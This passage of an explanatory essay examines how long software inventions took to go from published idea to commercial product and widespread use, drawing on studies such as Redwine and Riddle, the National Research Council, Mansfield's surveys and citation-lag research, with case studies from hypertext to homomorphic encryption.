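The next stage is to make certificates quantum-resistant too. Browser makers cannot do this alone, because authorities have to issue new certificates and site owners have to install them. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google expects authorities to offer the new certificates very early in 2027. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for full quantum resistance from 2029 to 2027, because it thinks AI-accelerated research has made the change more urgent. Many sites now renew their certificates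 automatically, so their owners may have much less to do than they would have in 2015.

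## Studies of software lags and the cases they leave out

Hypertext, relational databases, packet switching and public-key cryptography each took nine to 11 years to go from published idea to first commercial product. Studies with more cases give longer lags. Samuel Redwine and William Riddle found a mean of 17 years for software methods and tools, the National Research Council gives 10 to 15 years for major computing innovations, and Buxton gives 20 to 30. The figures differ largely because they cover different stretches of time. The samples also leave out many of the slowest inventions and some of the fastest.

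### Redwine and Riddle's 17 years

Redwine and Riddle published *Software Technology Maturation* in 1985, when the US Defense Department was worried that new software methods were reaching its projects too slowly. Experts in each field supplied case histories, and the two authors dated each technology's progress through six phases. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, describes what had to happen for a technology to enter each one:

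| Phase | What marks its start |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Researchers begin investigating the general problem |
| 2. Concept formulation | Somebody has a key idea or states the problem clearly |
| 3. Development and extension | A paper or demonstration presents a clear solution |
| 4. Internal enhancement and exploration | A usable version exists |
| 5. External enhancement and exploration | People outside the development group use it |
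| 6. Popularisation | There is substantial evidence that it works and is worth having |

The last phase had two milestones, use by 40 per cent of the community and then by 70 per cent. Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, takes the community to mean the people a technology suits, since a language for writing compilers is no use to most programmers.

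According to Pfleeger, the technologies studied took 11 to 23 years to go from concept formulation to the point where popularisation could begin. The average was 17 years, of which 7.5 came after the technology had been developed. Riddle published an earlier version of the study in 1984, and its title gave the "magic number" as 18 years, plus or minus three.

Accounts of the study disagree on some basic points. Locklear mentions 17 technologies in one place and 14 case studies in another, while Pfleeger lists 17 items. The difference may arise because some of Pfleeger's items are general headings, such as development standards, listed alongside specific examples of them. Locklear also says the 23-year case started at basic research, but writes elsewhere that the comparison began at concept formulation. Concept formulation is more likely, because both accounts support it and basic research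 rarely has a clear beginning.

This period starts before the idea is published (phase 3) and often ends after the first sale, because a company can sell a product before there is much evidence of its value. Seventeen years is therefore compatible with nine to 11 years from published idea to first commercial product.

The sample was also very mixed. It included the operating system Unix, the whole field of compiler construction and an Air Force regulation on buying software, which contractors had to follow. Pfleeger considers the study's definition of a technology imprecise. Redwine and Riddle listed factors that seemed to help or hinder adoption, but said they had too few cases to establish a normal timeline. They also doubted that anyone could predict one technology's timeline from those of others.

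### The National Research Council's chart

The National Research Council's *Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative* (1995) charts about a dozen innovations, including time-sharing, computer graphics and networking. Bars show when universities and companies researched each one and when it became a business. The Council concluded that at least 10 years, and more often 15, passed between the first research on a major idea and its commercial success. It expected future research to take just as long.

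Later editions of the chart make it less clear what the 10 to 15 years measure. In 2003 the National Research Council wrote that research led to new product categories after 10 to 15 years, and that these became billion-dollar industries. But it wrote that every case on the chart had taken decades to get from first concept to successful market. One of its examples of long-term research was speech recognition, where serious work began in the early 1970s. The first successful program for continuous speech on a personal computer came out about 25 years later, in 1997.

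Both statements can be true if the shorter period ends with the first significant product and the longer one ends with a large market. The National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) marked these events separately. Its dashed line starts at the first significant products, and its green line starts when annual revenue passed $1 billion.

The latest edition, the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), gives no typical figure. It says the time from basic research to commercial impact "varies widely" and that it is hard to predict which research will have an impact quickly. The National Academies also disclosed that the documentation behind the chart was not kept for reports before 2012. Without it, nobody can tell which paper or product set the date at either end of a bar, so the original figure of 10 to 15 years is difficult to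 check.

Buxton's 20 to 30 years probably come from the same chart. His source was a 2003 presentation to the Council's computing board by Butler Lampson, a computer scientist and Microsoft colleague. The technologies Buxton names, such as time-sharing, local networks, relational databases and chip design, match the Council's examples. His lags are longer because he counted until each technology became a billion-dollar industry. His figures are best treated as another reading of the Council's evidence, since they add few if any new cases.

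### The four cases compared

| | Hypertext | Relational databases | Packet switching | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published idea | 1965 | 1970 | 1964 | 1976 |
| Working prototype | 1968 | 1972 | 1969 | 1977 |
| First commercial product | 1974 | 1979 | 1975 | About 1986 |
| Widespread use | About 2000 | 1983–1999 | About 2000 | About the end of 2016 |
| **Years from idea to product** | 9 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
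| **Years from prototype to product** | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| **Years from product to widespread use** | 26 | 4–20 | 25 | About 30 |
| **Years from idea to widespread use** | 35 | 13–29 | 36 | 40 |

The prototype date for public-key cryptography is the year the inventors of RSA published an encrypted message as a challenge to readers of *Scientific American*. They needed a working program to produce the message. For hypertext and packet switching, widespread use means that half of American adults were online and so could use the Web. A worldwide measure would give much longer lags. In 2012, 48 years after Baran's reports, the National Research Council reported that one-third of the world's population was online.

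The lags from idea to product fall at the low end of the Council's 10 to 15 years, as one would expect if the Council counted from the start of research to commercial success, which usually comes after the first sale. The lags from prototype to product average seven years, close to the 7.5 years that Redwine and Riddle found between a developed technology and its popularisation. These two figures are only roughly comparable, because Redwine and Riddle were not timing the first sale.

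Three of the four lags from idea to widespread use are longer than Buxton's 30 years. An industry can take in a billion dollars a year long before half of its potential customers have bought anything.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The two sets of cases overlap, since networking and relational databases are also on the Council's chart. The narrow range of nine to 11 years also depends on which product is counted as the first. Counting Tymshare's Magnum would reduce the lag for relational databases to six years, and counting Guide would raise the lag for hypertext to 21.

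### Unfinished cases

According to Locklear, only six of Redwine and Riddle's 14 technologies had reached popularisation when the study came out. Compiler construction and the Air Force regulation reached it in 1975, structured programming in 1976, Unix in 1982, and software engineering and the programming system Smalltalk-80 in 1983. The other eight were censored cases. They included formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), and software metrics, which were still in phase 3.

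The mean of 17 years must therefore come from the finished technologies alone or include estimates for the others. If it comes from the finished ones, it is probably too short. A made-up example with five technologies and a study that stops in 1985 shows why:

| Technology | Idea | Ready | Actual lag | Lag known in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1960 | 1971 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 1962 | 1977 | 15 | 15 |
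| C | 1964 | 1983 | 19 | 19 |
| D | 1965 | 1990 | 25 | More than 20 |
| E | 1969 | 1999 | 30 | More than 16 |

The actual average for the five inventions is 20 years. If the study drops D and E because they are unfinished, it gets (11 + 15 + 19) / 3 = 15 years. Counting D and E as if they had finished in 1985 raises the average to 16.2 years, which is still too low.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. One solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each case for as long as its history is known:

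1. After 11 years, A is ready. Four of the five technologies, or 80 per cent, are still waiting.
2. After 15 years, B is ready. It is one of four still under observation, so the waiting share falls by a quarter, to 60 per cent.
3. After 16 years, E drops out of the calculation, because the study has no later information about it. The waiting share does not change.
4. After 19 years, C is ready. Only C and D were still under observation, so the waiting share halves to 30 per cent.

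The estimated median lag is 19 years, when the share still waiting first falls below half. This matches the actual median, while the median of the finished cases alone is 15 years. An exact match is lucky with so few cases. The method assumes that technologies that drop out early would have become products at about the same pace as the rest, which may be wrong if newer inventions are faster or slower than older ones.

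Redwine and Riddle stop counting when a technology is ready for popularisation, but such a technology may never become popular. Smalltalk-80 influenced many later programming languages, but only a small minority of programmers ever used it. A study that measured the time to widespread use would have to treat Smalltalk-80 as unfinished or as a failure.

### Choosing successful technologies

The National Research Council's chart has the same selection bias as Buxton's claim, because its examples were all successes. In 1995 the Council described each of the technologies it named as "now a multibillion-dollar business".

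The Council was also arguing for public spending on research. A long lag helped its argument, because few companies will pay for research that takes 10 years to earn anything. The Council acknowledged in 1995 that some research programmes had produced no clear result after many years, and in 2003 that its examples were "illustrative rather than exhaustive". But it still used the chart to predict how long future inventions would take.

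The chart leaves out slow and failed inventions, which makes the typical lag look shorter. It also leaves out inventions that companies developed quickly without public money, which makes the lag look longer. The chart therefore cannot show which effect is larger.

*Gold and Fool's Gold* (Lampson, 2006), a set of slides for a talk, suggests that the missing group is large. It sorts ideas from computer systems research by whether they had worked. Nine had, including packet networks, relational databases and the Web. Ten had not, or not yet, and about four more were listed as "maybe". A chart of only the successes would leave out about 14 of the 23 ideas. That share is only a rough guide, because this is one expert's list and entries such as "security" are too broad to count as inventions.

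Lampson's judgements also changed. The abstract of his Oxford lecture, *Computer Systems Research*, listed formal methods, the field that includes formal verification, among the ideas that had not worked out. It listed RISC, a simpler processor design, as still in doubt. The abstract of his 2006 talk instead listed RISC as not having worked out and formal methods as still in doubt. But the Council included RISC in its chart of billion-dollar industries, and Buxton cited it as a technology that had taken 30 years to succeed. Nearly every smartphone now contains a RISC processor. Whether a sample includes an unfinished or disputed case can therefore depend on who sorts the cases and when.

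### Fast and slow inventions

Some well-known software reached the market in much less than the Council's 10 years, and some took much longer. The six cases below show how wide the range is, but they are extremes, so their average would be meaningless.

| Invention | Start | First commercial product | Lag in years | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisiCalc | Prototype, 1978 | 1979 | 1 | Discontinued, but spreadsheets are standard office software |
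| PageRank | Paper, 1998 | Google, 1998 | Under 1 | Google is still the leading search engine |
| Bitcoin | Paper, 2008 | Sales for dollars, 2009 | 1 | Widely traded, but few people shop with it |
| MapReduce | Paper, 2004 | Hadoop products, 2009 | 5 | Newer systems have largely replaced it |
| Homomorphic encryption | First full method, 2009 | 2021 at the latest | 12 or less | In use for a few narrow tasks |
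| Formal verification | Paper, 1967 | 1998 at the latest | 31 or less | Common in chip design, rare in ordinary software |

VisiCalc was the first spreadsheet for personal computers. Dan Bricklin thought of it in 1978 while he was a student at Harvard Business School, and wrote a rough version that autumn. He and Bob Frankston had it on sale for the Apple II in October 1979. It displayed a grid of numbers and formulas, and if a manager changed a product's price, every total that depended on it changed at once.

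That makes the lag about a year. Locklear, following a case study by Christopher Scaffidi, instead names Richard Mattessich as the inventor of the spreadsheet. An accounting professor, he proposed in 1961 that companies should set out their budgets as linked tables for a computer to calculate. Counting from his paper gives a lag of 18 years.

Under the rule proposed for hypertext, the lag depends on the product's job. If the job is to calculate a budget from linked tables, Mattessich described it and the lag is 18 years. If the job is to let someone change a figure and immediately see the result, his work does not qualify, because users of large computers at that time typically handed in a batch of figures and waited for a printout. VisiCalc's customers were paying for the immediate result, so one year is the better figure. But such a product needed cheap personal computers, and the Apple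 II had been on sale only since 1977.

The spreadsheet's adoption was less remarkable. According to a figure Locklear cites, about 10 per cent of Americans who used a computer at work in 1989, ten years after VisiCalc's release, used spreadsheets. Many of the others, such as airline booking clerks, had no use for spreadsheets, so the share among people who did must have been higher.

PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine, ranks a web page by the links that lead to it, and a link from a highly ranked page counts for more. Sergey Brin and Larry Page described it in a 1998 paper and founded Google that September. Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin had ranked scientific journals in a similar way in 1976, using citations instead of links. Counting from 1976 gives a lag of 22 years, although there was no Web to search for most of that time. PageRank is an awkward case for the Council's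 claim that commercialisation seldom takes less than 10 years, because it came from the kind of publicly funded university research that the Council was defending. The Council's 2003 report listed the Stanford work on ranking among the benefits of federal funding.

Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, published a description in October 2008 and released the software in January 2009. By the end of that year people were selling bitcoins for dollars. Bitcoin's original purpose was paying for goods, and for that use it is still a censored case, meaning that the lag can't yet be measured. David Chaum had proposed a different form of digital cash in the early 1980s, and his company, DigiCash, went bankrupt in 1998.

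Bitcoin is also a good test of Buxton's theory. In January 2008 he wrote that any technology that would have a significant impact in the next 10 years was already at least 10 years old. Nakamoto's paper appeared 10 months later, and by the end of 2017 Bitcoin was famous and people had invested many billions of dollars in it. Bitcoin fits the theory if its age is counted from the earlier idea of digital cash, but almost any invention is at least 10 years old by that standard.

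MapReduce reached the market quickly for a different reason. It is a method for dividing a large calculation among thousands of computers. To count how often each word appears on a billion web pages, for example, each computer counts the words in its share, and other computers then add up the totals for each word. Google had been using the method for more than a year when it published a description in December 2004. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella wrote a free version, which became the Hadoop project in 2006, and companies were selling products and services based on it by 2009.

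The lag from published idea to commercial product was five years, but the working prototype came before the publication. In 2012 the Council cited MapReduce as a case of industry giving academic researchers new ideas, whereas in most of its cases industry was developing ideas that had begun as research. Measuring the lag from a company's paper leaves out the time the company had already spent on the invention in private.

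Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Ron Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978. RSA can already do part of the job. With the small keys used earlier (33 and 3 public, 7 private), a computer that does not have the private key can multiply two encrypted numbers:

```
Encrypt 2: 2^3 = 8                                    → 8
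Encrypt 4: 4^3 = 64 = 1 × 33 + 31                     → 31
Multiply:  8 × 31 = 248 = 7 × 33 + 17                 → 17
Decrypt:   17^7 = 410,338,673 = 12,434,505 × 33 + 8   → 8
```

A computer can multiply two numbers encrypted with RSA, such as 2 and 4, without seeing either one. But RSA doesn't allow encrypted numbers to be added this way, and a general program needs both operations. In 2009, Craig Gentry found the first method that allowed any number of additions and multiplications, but it was far too slow for practical use. Microsoft built a limited form of homomorphic encryption into its Edge browser in 2021 to check whether a user's passwords had leaked, and Apple began using it on iPhones in 2024 for tasks such as identifying callers.

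The lag to Edge is 43 years from the 1978 proposal, or 12 years from Gentry's method. Twelve years is the better measure of how long the invention took to become a product, because the 1978 paper set a goal without a secure way to reach it, and finding one took 31 years. Homomorphic encryption is still a censored case for general computing, because it remains much slower than working on unencrypted data.

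Formal verification has had a working theory since 1967, when Robert Floyd published a method for proving programs correct. Tony Hoare extended the method in 1969. An automatic metro line opened in Paris in 1998 with safety software that its makers had proved correct, so customers could buy verified software within 31 years of Floyd's paper, and perhaps earlier.

In his 2006 slides, Lampson gave two reasons why proving programs correct had not spread further. Proving a whole system correct took too much work as systems grew, and people could not write a correct specification of what a large system should do. For example, in 2009 researchers in Australia finished proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, and needed a proof of about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of code.

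In 2020 the National Academies listed formal methods among the fields that had revived after a slow period. They attributed the revival to more useful tools and to customers who had come to value protection against attacks. Most software is still sold without a proof of correctness, however. Formal verification was one of Redwine and Riddle's unfinished cases in 1985, and it has yet to reach widespread use, 59 years after Floyd's paper.

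## Whether software lags were shorter than in other industries

A lag of nine to 11 years from published idea to first commercial product is short or long only in comparison with other industries. People often say that software moves faster, but testing this requires timing software, drugs, chemicals and machinery between the same two stages, which separate studies rarely do. Redwine and Riddle's average of 17 years for software methods is more than twice the seven years that the economist Edwin Mansfield found for American industry. However, Mansfield timed a shorter stretch, from the last piece of academic research a product needed to its first sale. The few studies that measure several industries the same way each cover only part of the path from idea to widespread use.

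### From academic research to first sale

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven industries. He asked their research executives which new products and processes of 1975 to 1985 would have taken at least a year longer without academic research from the previous 15 years. The firms then estimated the time between the research and the first commercial introduction. He also asked about innovations that the firm could have developed without the research, but only with much more time and money.

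| Industry | Firms | New products that needed the research | Lag in years, research needed | Lag in years, research very helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 7 | 16% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Electrical equipment | 14 | 6% | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Chemicals | 15 | 4% | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Information processing | 25 | 11% | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Drugs | 6 | 27% | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| Metals | 6 | 13% | 9.8 | 5.1 |

The seventh industry was oil, where Mansfield had only three firms and too little reliable data to give a lag.

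Information processing has the fourth-shortest lag of the six industries in both columns, and its 7.0-year lag for research that was needed equals the average. It was slower than instruments and electrical equipment and faster than drugs. Its position relative to chemicals and metals depends on the column. The metals figure falls from 9.8 years in one column to 5.1 in the other, which suggests that an average from six firms is not very reliable. Some firms could only approximate their dates, and others could not supply any.

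Part of the variation came from the size of the firms. Mansfield fitted this formula to the lags in the first of the two columns:

```
Lag in years = 5.72 + 0.38 × (annual sales in billions of dollars)
                    + 5.68 if the firm is in metals
```

The formula predicts a lag of 6.1 years for a firm with sales of $1 billion and 9.5 years for one with sales of $10 billion. This 3.4-year difference is larger than the 1.8-year difference between information processing and drugs. With firm size held constant, only metals was noticeably slower, and Mansfield advised caution even about that. The formula explains only 30 per cent of the variation between firms, and its predictions are implausible for the very largest. IBM's sales in 1985 were about $50 billion, so the formula predicts a lag of nearly 25 years, but the survey excluded any research more than 15 years old.

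The 15-year limit may also have hidden real differences between industries. If three software products took 4, 8 and 12 years and three drugs took 6, 12 and 24, the true averages would be 8 and 14 years. A 15-year limit would exclude the slowest drug, reducing the drug average to 9 years and the gap between the industries from six years to one. People in the drug industry told Mansfield that 15 years was too short for them, so his figures may understate how much shorter the lags were in computing than in drugs. The limit seems to have had less effect on the overall average. An earlier study by the consultants Gellman Associates had no such limit and found an average of 7.2 years for innovations from 1953 to 1973, though Mansfield warned that its data differed from his in other ways.

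A bigger problem is that "information processing" probably meant mostly computer makers. Mansfield described all seven industries as manufacturing, and he took his firms from *Business Week*'s list of companies with large research budgets. Computer makers did write software, as IBM did with SQL/DS, but their average also included disk drives and processors. Young software companies were unlikely to be on such a list. Gellman's data suggest that this matters, because firms with fewer than 100 employees introduced almost 60 per cent of the innovations based on academic research and only about 20 per cent of the others. Oracle, RSA Data Security and Google were all small when they released their first products. If small firms are quicker, as the formula implies, the survey overstated the lag for software. It may have done the same for drugs, since academics also founded many of the early biotechnology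 companies.

Mansfield's method also gives shorter lags than those in the four main cases, because he counted from the last finding a product needed. By that method, the lag for SQL/DS would be two years, counted from the 1979 paper on System R's optimiser, instead of 11 years from Codd's 1970 paper. His survey covered only academic research, so it would have excluded both of these papers, which came from IBM, and Baran's work at RAND. Public-key cryptography fits the survey's definition best. RSA came out of a university in 1977 and MailSafe was on sale by about 1986, a lag of nine years.

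Mansfield (1998) repeated the survey for 1986 to 1994 in an update also called *Academic research and industrial innovation*. It covered 77 firms and replaced the oil industry with machinery. Mansfield found that about the same proportion of innovations depended on recent academic research, but that the lag had become significantly shorter. This lag was an average across all the industries, so the change is not evidence that computing's lag had shortened more than the others'.

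In Mansfield's surveys, computing's lag was about average for research-intensive industries and probably shorter than that of drugs. The surveys therefore give little support to the claim that software reached its first customers sooner than other industries' products. Software alone might have had a shorter lag, but Mansfield did not measure it separately.

### From one paper to the next

Another way to compare fields is to see how quickly researchers use each other's work. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, analysed 2.4 million papers that 110 American universities published between 1981 and 1999, along with 18.8 million citations between them. They estimated how the chance that one paper cites another changes with the number of years between them, L:

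```
Chance of a citation = a × e^(−bL) × (1 − e^(−cL))
```

The term in brackets rises as more people learn of the older paper, and e^(−bL) falls as the paper goes out of date. Because c is tiny, the chance peaks after almost exactly 1/b years. In chemistry b is 0.351, so the peak comes after 1 / 0.351 = 2.85 years. In computer science b is only 0.671 times as large, which puts the peak at 4.25 years. Computer science was the slowest of the six main fields:

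| Field of the citing paper | Citing another university | Citing the same university | Firms citing universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 4.25 | 1.90 | 4.12 |
| Engineering | 3.83 | 1.82 | 3.91 |
| Medicine | 3.09 | 2.02 | 2.89 |
| Chemistry | 2.85 | 1.65 | 2.56 |
| Biology | 2.61 | 1.84 | 2.57 |
| Physics | 1.75 | 1.36 | 2.06 |

These figures are the lags at which citations were most frequent. The average lag is about twice as long, because some papers are cited for decades. That is why the 2006 version gives a typical peak of about three years, while the version published under the same title by Adams and Clemmons (2013) gives an average of six years for the same period.

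Much of computer science's slowness seems to come from its journals. Suppose a journal takes three years to publish a paper, which appears in 1990. A researcher at another university reads it that year, spends a year on a follow-up and waits three years for publication, so the citation appears in 1994, after a lag of four years. A colleague at the author's own university reads the draft in 1988 and takes just as long to write and publish a follow-up, so her citation appears in 1992, after a lag of two years. Both needed only a year to use the idea. In the data, the lag for citations to other universities exceeds the lag for citations to the same university by 2.35 years in computer science, the largest difference of any field. Within a university, medicine has a longer lag than computer science. Adams and colleagues cite earlier research by Glenn Ellison, who found that computer science journals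 took especially long to review and revise papers.

The data also came from journals, whereas computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. Nelson's 1965 paper on hypertext, the System R paper on choosing access paths and Google's description of MapReduce were all conference papers. A count of journal articles therefore misses some of the quickest ways ideas spread in computing.

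These lags are also hard to interpret as speeds, because the formula lets fields differ in b, which governs how fast papers go out of date, but uses the same c for all of them. A late peak could therefore mean that computer scientists are slow to notice new work, or that their papers stay useful for longer. For example, the fact that programmers cite Codd's 1970 paper decades later is weak evidence that his idea spread slowly.

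The results for companies are mixed as well. Among the 200 American firms with the largest research budgets, citations to university papers by software and business services firms peaked after 2.91 years, averaged over six fields. That was level with metals firms but slower than drug companies, at 2.55 years. The averages cover different fields, however. The software figure includes computer science papers, which are slow to be cited in every industry, while drug and metals firms cited too few of them to be counted. When Adams and colleagues allowed for publication delays and each firm's research spending, science appeared to reach software, drugs, instruments and communications faster than other industries. But software firms' citations to computer science papers peaked after 3.99 years, later than the 3.14 years for makers of transport equipment.

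Taken at face value, the results show that computer science was slow to build on its own papers, but this may be due more to its journals than to its ideas. Software companies may have been faster than most at picking up university research. Neither result measures the time from a paper to a product, since a company can cite a paper years before it sells anything based on it, or never sell anything based on it.

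### From papers to patents

Computing looks much faster in patents. Adams and colleagues applied the same formula to 356,000 patents that the 200 firms received between 1975 and 1999, and found how long it took for other firms' patents to cite them most often:

| Technology of the citing patent | Years to peak citation |
|---|---|
| Electrical and electronic | 3.77 |
| Computers and communications | 3.79 |
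| Mechanical | 4.67 |
| Other | 5.21 |
| Drugs and medical | 5.40 |
| Chemical | 5.83 |

Computing was the slowest field in papers but practically tied for the fastest in patents. New computing patents tended to build on patents about two years younger than those chemical patents built on. This is computing's clearest lead in any of these studies, but it covers chips and telephone equipment as well as programs. It could also mean that computing patents go out of date sooner, because the same formula is used to measure that. Both dates are patent dates, so the result shows how fast inventors followed each other, not how long inventions took to become products.

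In *The Dual Frontier*, Jones and Ahmadpoor (2017) traced chains of citations from patents back to scientific journal articles. They found that such chains connected most patents and most cited articles. Many of these links were indirect, running through at least one more article.

The length of a citation chain is measured in steps, not years, so a short chain isn't evidence of speed. A patent can cite an article directly after 15 years, or reach it through an intermediate article after five. Adams and colleagues mention an estimate by Lee Branstetter and Yoshiaki Ogura that patents most often cited papers from California's research universities after 8.33 years, but they give no separate figure for computer science, so the estimate can't be used to compare computing with other fields.

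Patent dates are a poor guide to when software became a product, because a patent can come long before the product or after it. The inventors of RSA applied for their patent in 1977, within months of finding the method, and received it in 1983, about three years before MailSafe went on sale. PageRank's patent was granted in 2001, when Google had been running for three years. Using patent dates as product dates would make RSA's lag look shorter than it was and PageRank's look longer.

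Many important programs had no patent. VisiCalc's makers never patented it, at a time when American courts were wary of software patents, and CERN gave the Web away. Chemical and drug companies depend much more on patents, so a comparison based on patents covers most of their important inventions but an unrepresentative selection of software's. Even where a software patent exists, its citations may not show where the idea came from, because patent examiners and lawyers choose many of them to mark off what the inventor may not claim.

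### From first product to widespread use

The comparisons leave out the longest part of most software lags, the time from first commercial product to widespread use. Mansfield's surveys end with the first commercial introduction, and the citation studies do not track products at all. This stage took between four and about 30 years in the four main cases, but none of these studies has a matching figure for drugs, metals or machinery. They also do not isolate the time from working prototype to first commercial product, so they provide no figure to compare with the four cases' average of seven years. Mansfield's lags cannot fill that gap because they start from a research finding, which may come long before a working prototype.

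In 1990, the economist James Adams found that, across the whole economy, scientific papers had their greatest effect on productivity after an average of roughly 20 years. This is much longer than the lag from research to first sale, which makes sense if firms need years to adopt a new product and learn to use it well. But the average is for science in general, so it doesn't show whether computing was faster or slower than other fields.

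Adams and colleagues describe two classic economics papers on how individual products spread. Zvi Griliches found in 1957 that American farmers took up hybrid corn faster where it was more profitable, and Mansfield found in 1963 that railways switched to diesel locomotives as their advantages over steam grew. Comparing either product with software requires deciding what counts as half of the possible users. For corn it might be half of the farmers or half of the land, and if large farms switched early, hybrid corn would have reached half of the land first. The choice matters even more for encryption on the Web, which took 22 years to cover half of desktop page loads but probably only about five to cover most online payments. Which figure is used could determine whether encryption appears to have spread faster than hybrid corn.

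## What shortens and lengthens software lags

Software does not seem to have reached its first customers much sooner than other industries' products did, despite several advantages. A software company needs no factory, rarely needs official approval, can copy its product for almost nothing, and can fix faults after release. But each advantage shortens only part of the lag, and none does much to shorten the time between a published idea and a working prototype. That time depends on somebody finding out how to do the job, which took 31 years for homomorphic encryption.

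### Four reasons to expect short lags

Software needs no factory, which should shorten the lag from working prototype to first commercial product. For VisiCalc that lag was about a year, but it averaged seven years in the four main cases. Before a prototype that its authors can use becomes a product that strangers will pay for, someone has to make it reliable, write the manuals and arrange customer support. Some software also needs expensive equipment. Telenet had nothing to sell until it had leased lines and installed switches in the cities it served.

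Most software needs no official approval, which should also bring forward the first commercial product. A new drug goes through years of trials before anyone may sell it, whereas Oracle needed no regulator's permission to sell a database. Exceptions include software that flies aircraft, and Telenet, which had to apply to become a regulated carrier. Customers can also be as demanding as a regulator. *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) describes how large organisations run a new system alongside the old one until they trust it. For many months, they may have to duplicate machines and programs that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Such tests delay widespread use more than the first sale.

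In three of the four main cases, widespread use came 25 years or more after the first product, even though software is so cheap to copy that a seller can supply a million customers almost as easily as a thousand. Changing an organisation to make use of a program is still expensive. Bresnahan and Greenstein point out that sellers can reuse a successful design tens of millions of times. But when a bank reorganises its branches around a new system, the solution it works out may suit only that bank.

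A company that can fix faults later can release its first commercial version earlier. This works well for a game or a web browser but badly for an airline's reservation system, because the airline cannot sell seats while the system is down. Being easy to change can also slow a technology's spread. Locklear says that Redwine and Riddle counted it as a hindrance, because people alter such a technology as they introduce it.

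### Waiting for cheaper computers

Many programs worked long before most customers could afford a computer to run them. Suppose that a program needs a $1 million computer, customers will pay only $10,000 for one, and the price of that much computing halves every two years. The wait is:

```
log2(1,000,000 / 10,000) = 6.64 halvings
6.64 × 2 years           = 13.3 years
```

Better programming helps less than one might expect, because making the program twice as efficient would save only one halving, or two years.

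Three-dimensional shading fits this pattern. It makes a computer-drawn object look solid by calculating how much light each point on its surface reflects. The National Research Council reports that federally funded researchers developed the fundamental methods in the 1960s. The methods had limited use, only on high-performance machines, until they entered consumer products in the 1990s. Slow hardware explains much of the delay. A screen of 640 by 480 points that changes 30 times a second needs about 9.2 million brightness calculations a second, each taking several instructions. A typical mainframe of the late 1960s carried out roughly a million instructions a second.

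Hardware explains less of the roughly 25 years that continuous speech recognition took to reach personal computers. People run their words together, so a program has to compare many possible ways of dividing up the sound, which takes a lot of computing. But researchers were also still developing the statistical methods that the later programs used. The Council does not try to separate the two causes.

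Cheaper hardware can also destroy a market, as it did for virtual machines. A virtual machine is software that imitates a whole computer, so one physical computer can do the work of several. IBM pioneered them in the 1960s to let many users share a mainframe, each as if they had it to themselves. Temple University's *Virtual Machines* dates IBM's VM operating system to 1972, so customers did not wait long for a product. Then computers became cheap enough that fewer people needed to share one. According to the magazine ACM Queue, virtual machines of this kind "virtually disappeared during the 1980s and 1990s", with IBM's business systems among the few exceptions.

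In 1997, Mendel Rosenblum and his colleagues at Stanford University revived the idea of running several ordinary operating systems on one large computer. Their company, VMware, made this possible on a standard personal computer in 1998, according to ACM Queue. The National Academies call the result a vital foundation for cloud computing, in which customers rent computers in a distant data centre. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies whose cloud services rely on it, according to Communications of the ACM.

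Sharing one scarce mainframe, as IBM did in the 1960s, is a different job from dividing up a building full of cheap computers, as the cloud does. Under the rule proposed for hypertext, the first job had a short lag, and the lag for the second should be counted from the 1990s. Treating them as one job and counting from IBM's work to the cloud gives a lag of about 40 years.

### The work that users have to do

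Once better hardware was on sale, American organisations bought it fairly quickly. Greenstein's *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* found that between 1968 and 1983 the average mainframe in use was at most six or seven years behind the best. It found little evidence that slow purchases of new hardware explained why the economic benefits of computing took so long to appear.

To explain the lag, Bresnahan and Greenstein looked at what users do after they buy a technology. They use the term co-invention for the applications, jobs and procedures that users must devise before the technology is valuable to them. They studied the move from mainframes to client/server computing. In a mainframe system, a central computer did nearly all the work, and staff used terminals that were often awkward. In a client/server system, a personal computer handles the screen and the typing and requests records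 over a network from another computer, the server. In the late 1980s, technologists expected organisations to switch quickly.

Bresnahan and Greenstein used annual surveys to follow 12,545 American computer sites that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60 per cent of all such sites. They recorded when each site first added server equipment and when it removed its last mainframe. Then they tested whether the software a site used in 1989 predicted those dates.

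By the end of 1994, 7,515 sites had started, or 5,316 on a stricter definition of a server. Only 1,857, about 15 per cent, had removed their last mainframe. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because 2,549 sites closed, moved their computing elsewhere or stopped answering the survey, and Bresnahan and Greenstein treated these as censored.

| Explanation for slow switching | Prediction | Result |
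|---|---|---|
| Mainframe makers had locked customers in | Sites that used the makers' own software start and finish late | They started late, but there was little sign that they finished late |
| Computer departments obstructed change | Sites that wrote much of their own software start and finish late | Those with complex systems started late but did not finish late |
| Complex sites had the most to gain | Complex sites switch first | They switched last |
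| Complex sites had the most work to do | Complex sites switch last | They did |

Sites that used computers mainly for scientific calculations moved fastest, because few other employees' jobs depended on how the system worked. If a quarter of a site's software was scientific, its expected wait before starting was about 13 per cent shorter than if that quarter had been basic system software. Oil, chemical and electronics companies tended to start and finish early, while banks, insurers and local governments tended to do both late.

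This order slowed the later switchers further, because organisations learn most from others like themselves. An insurer could use little of what an oil company learned by moving its simulations of rock formations. Some sites also stayed on their mainframes because they relied on software from small independent firms. Many of these firms served markets too small to justify the cost of rewriting a program for the new systems.

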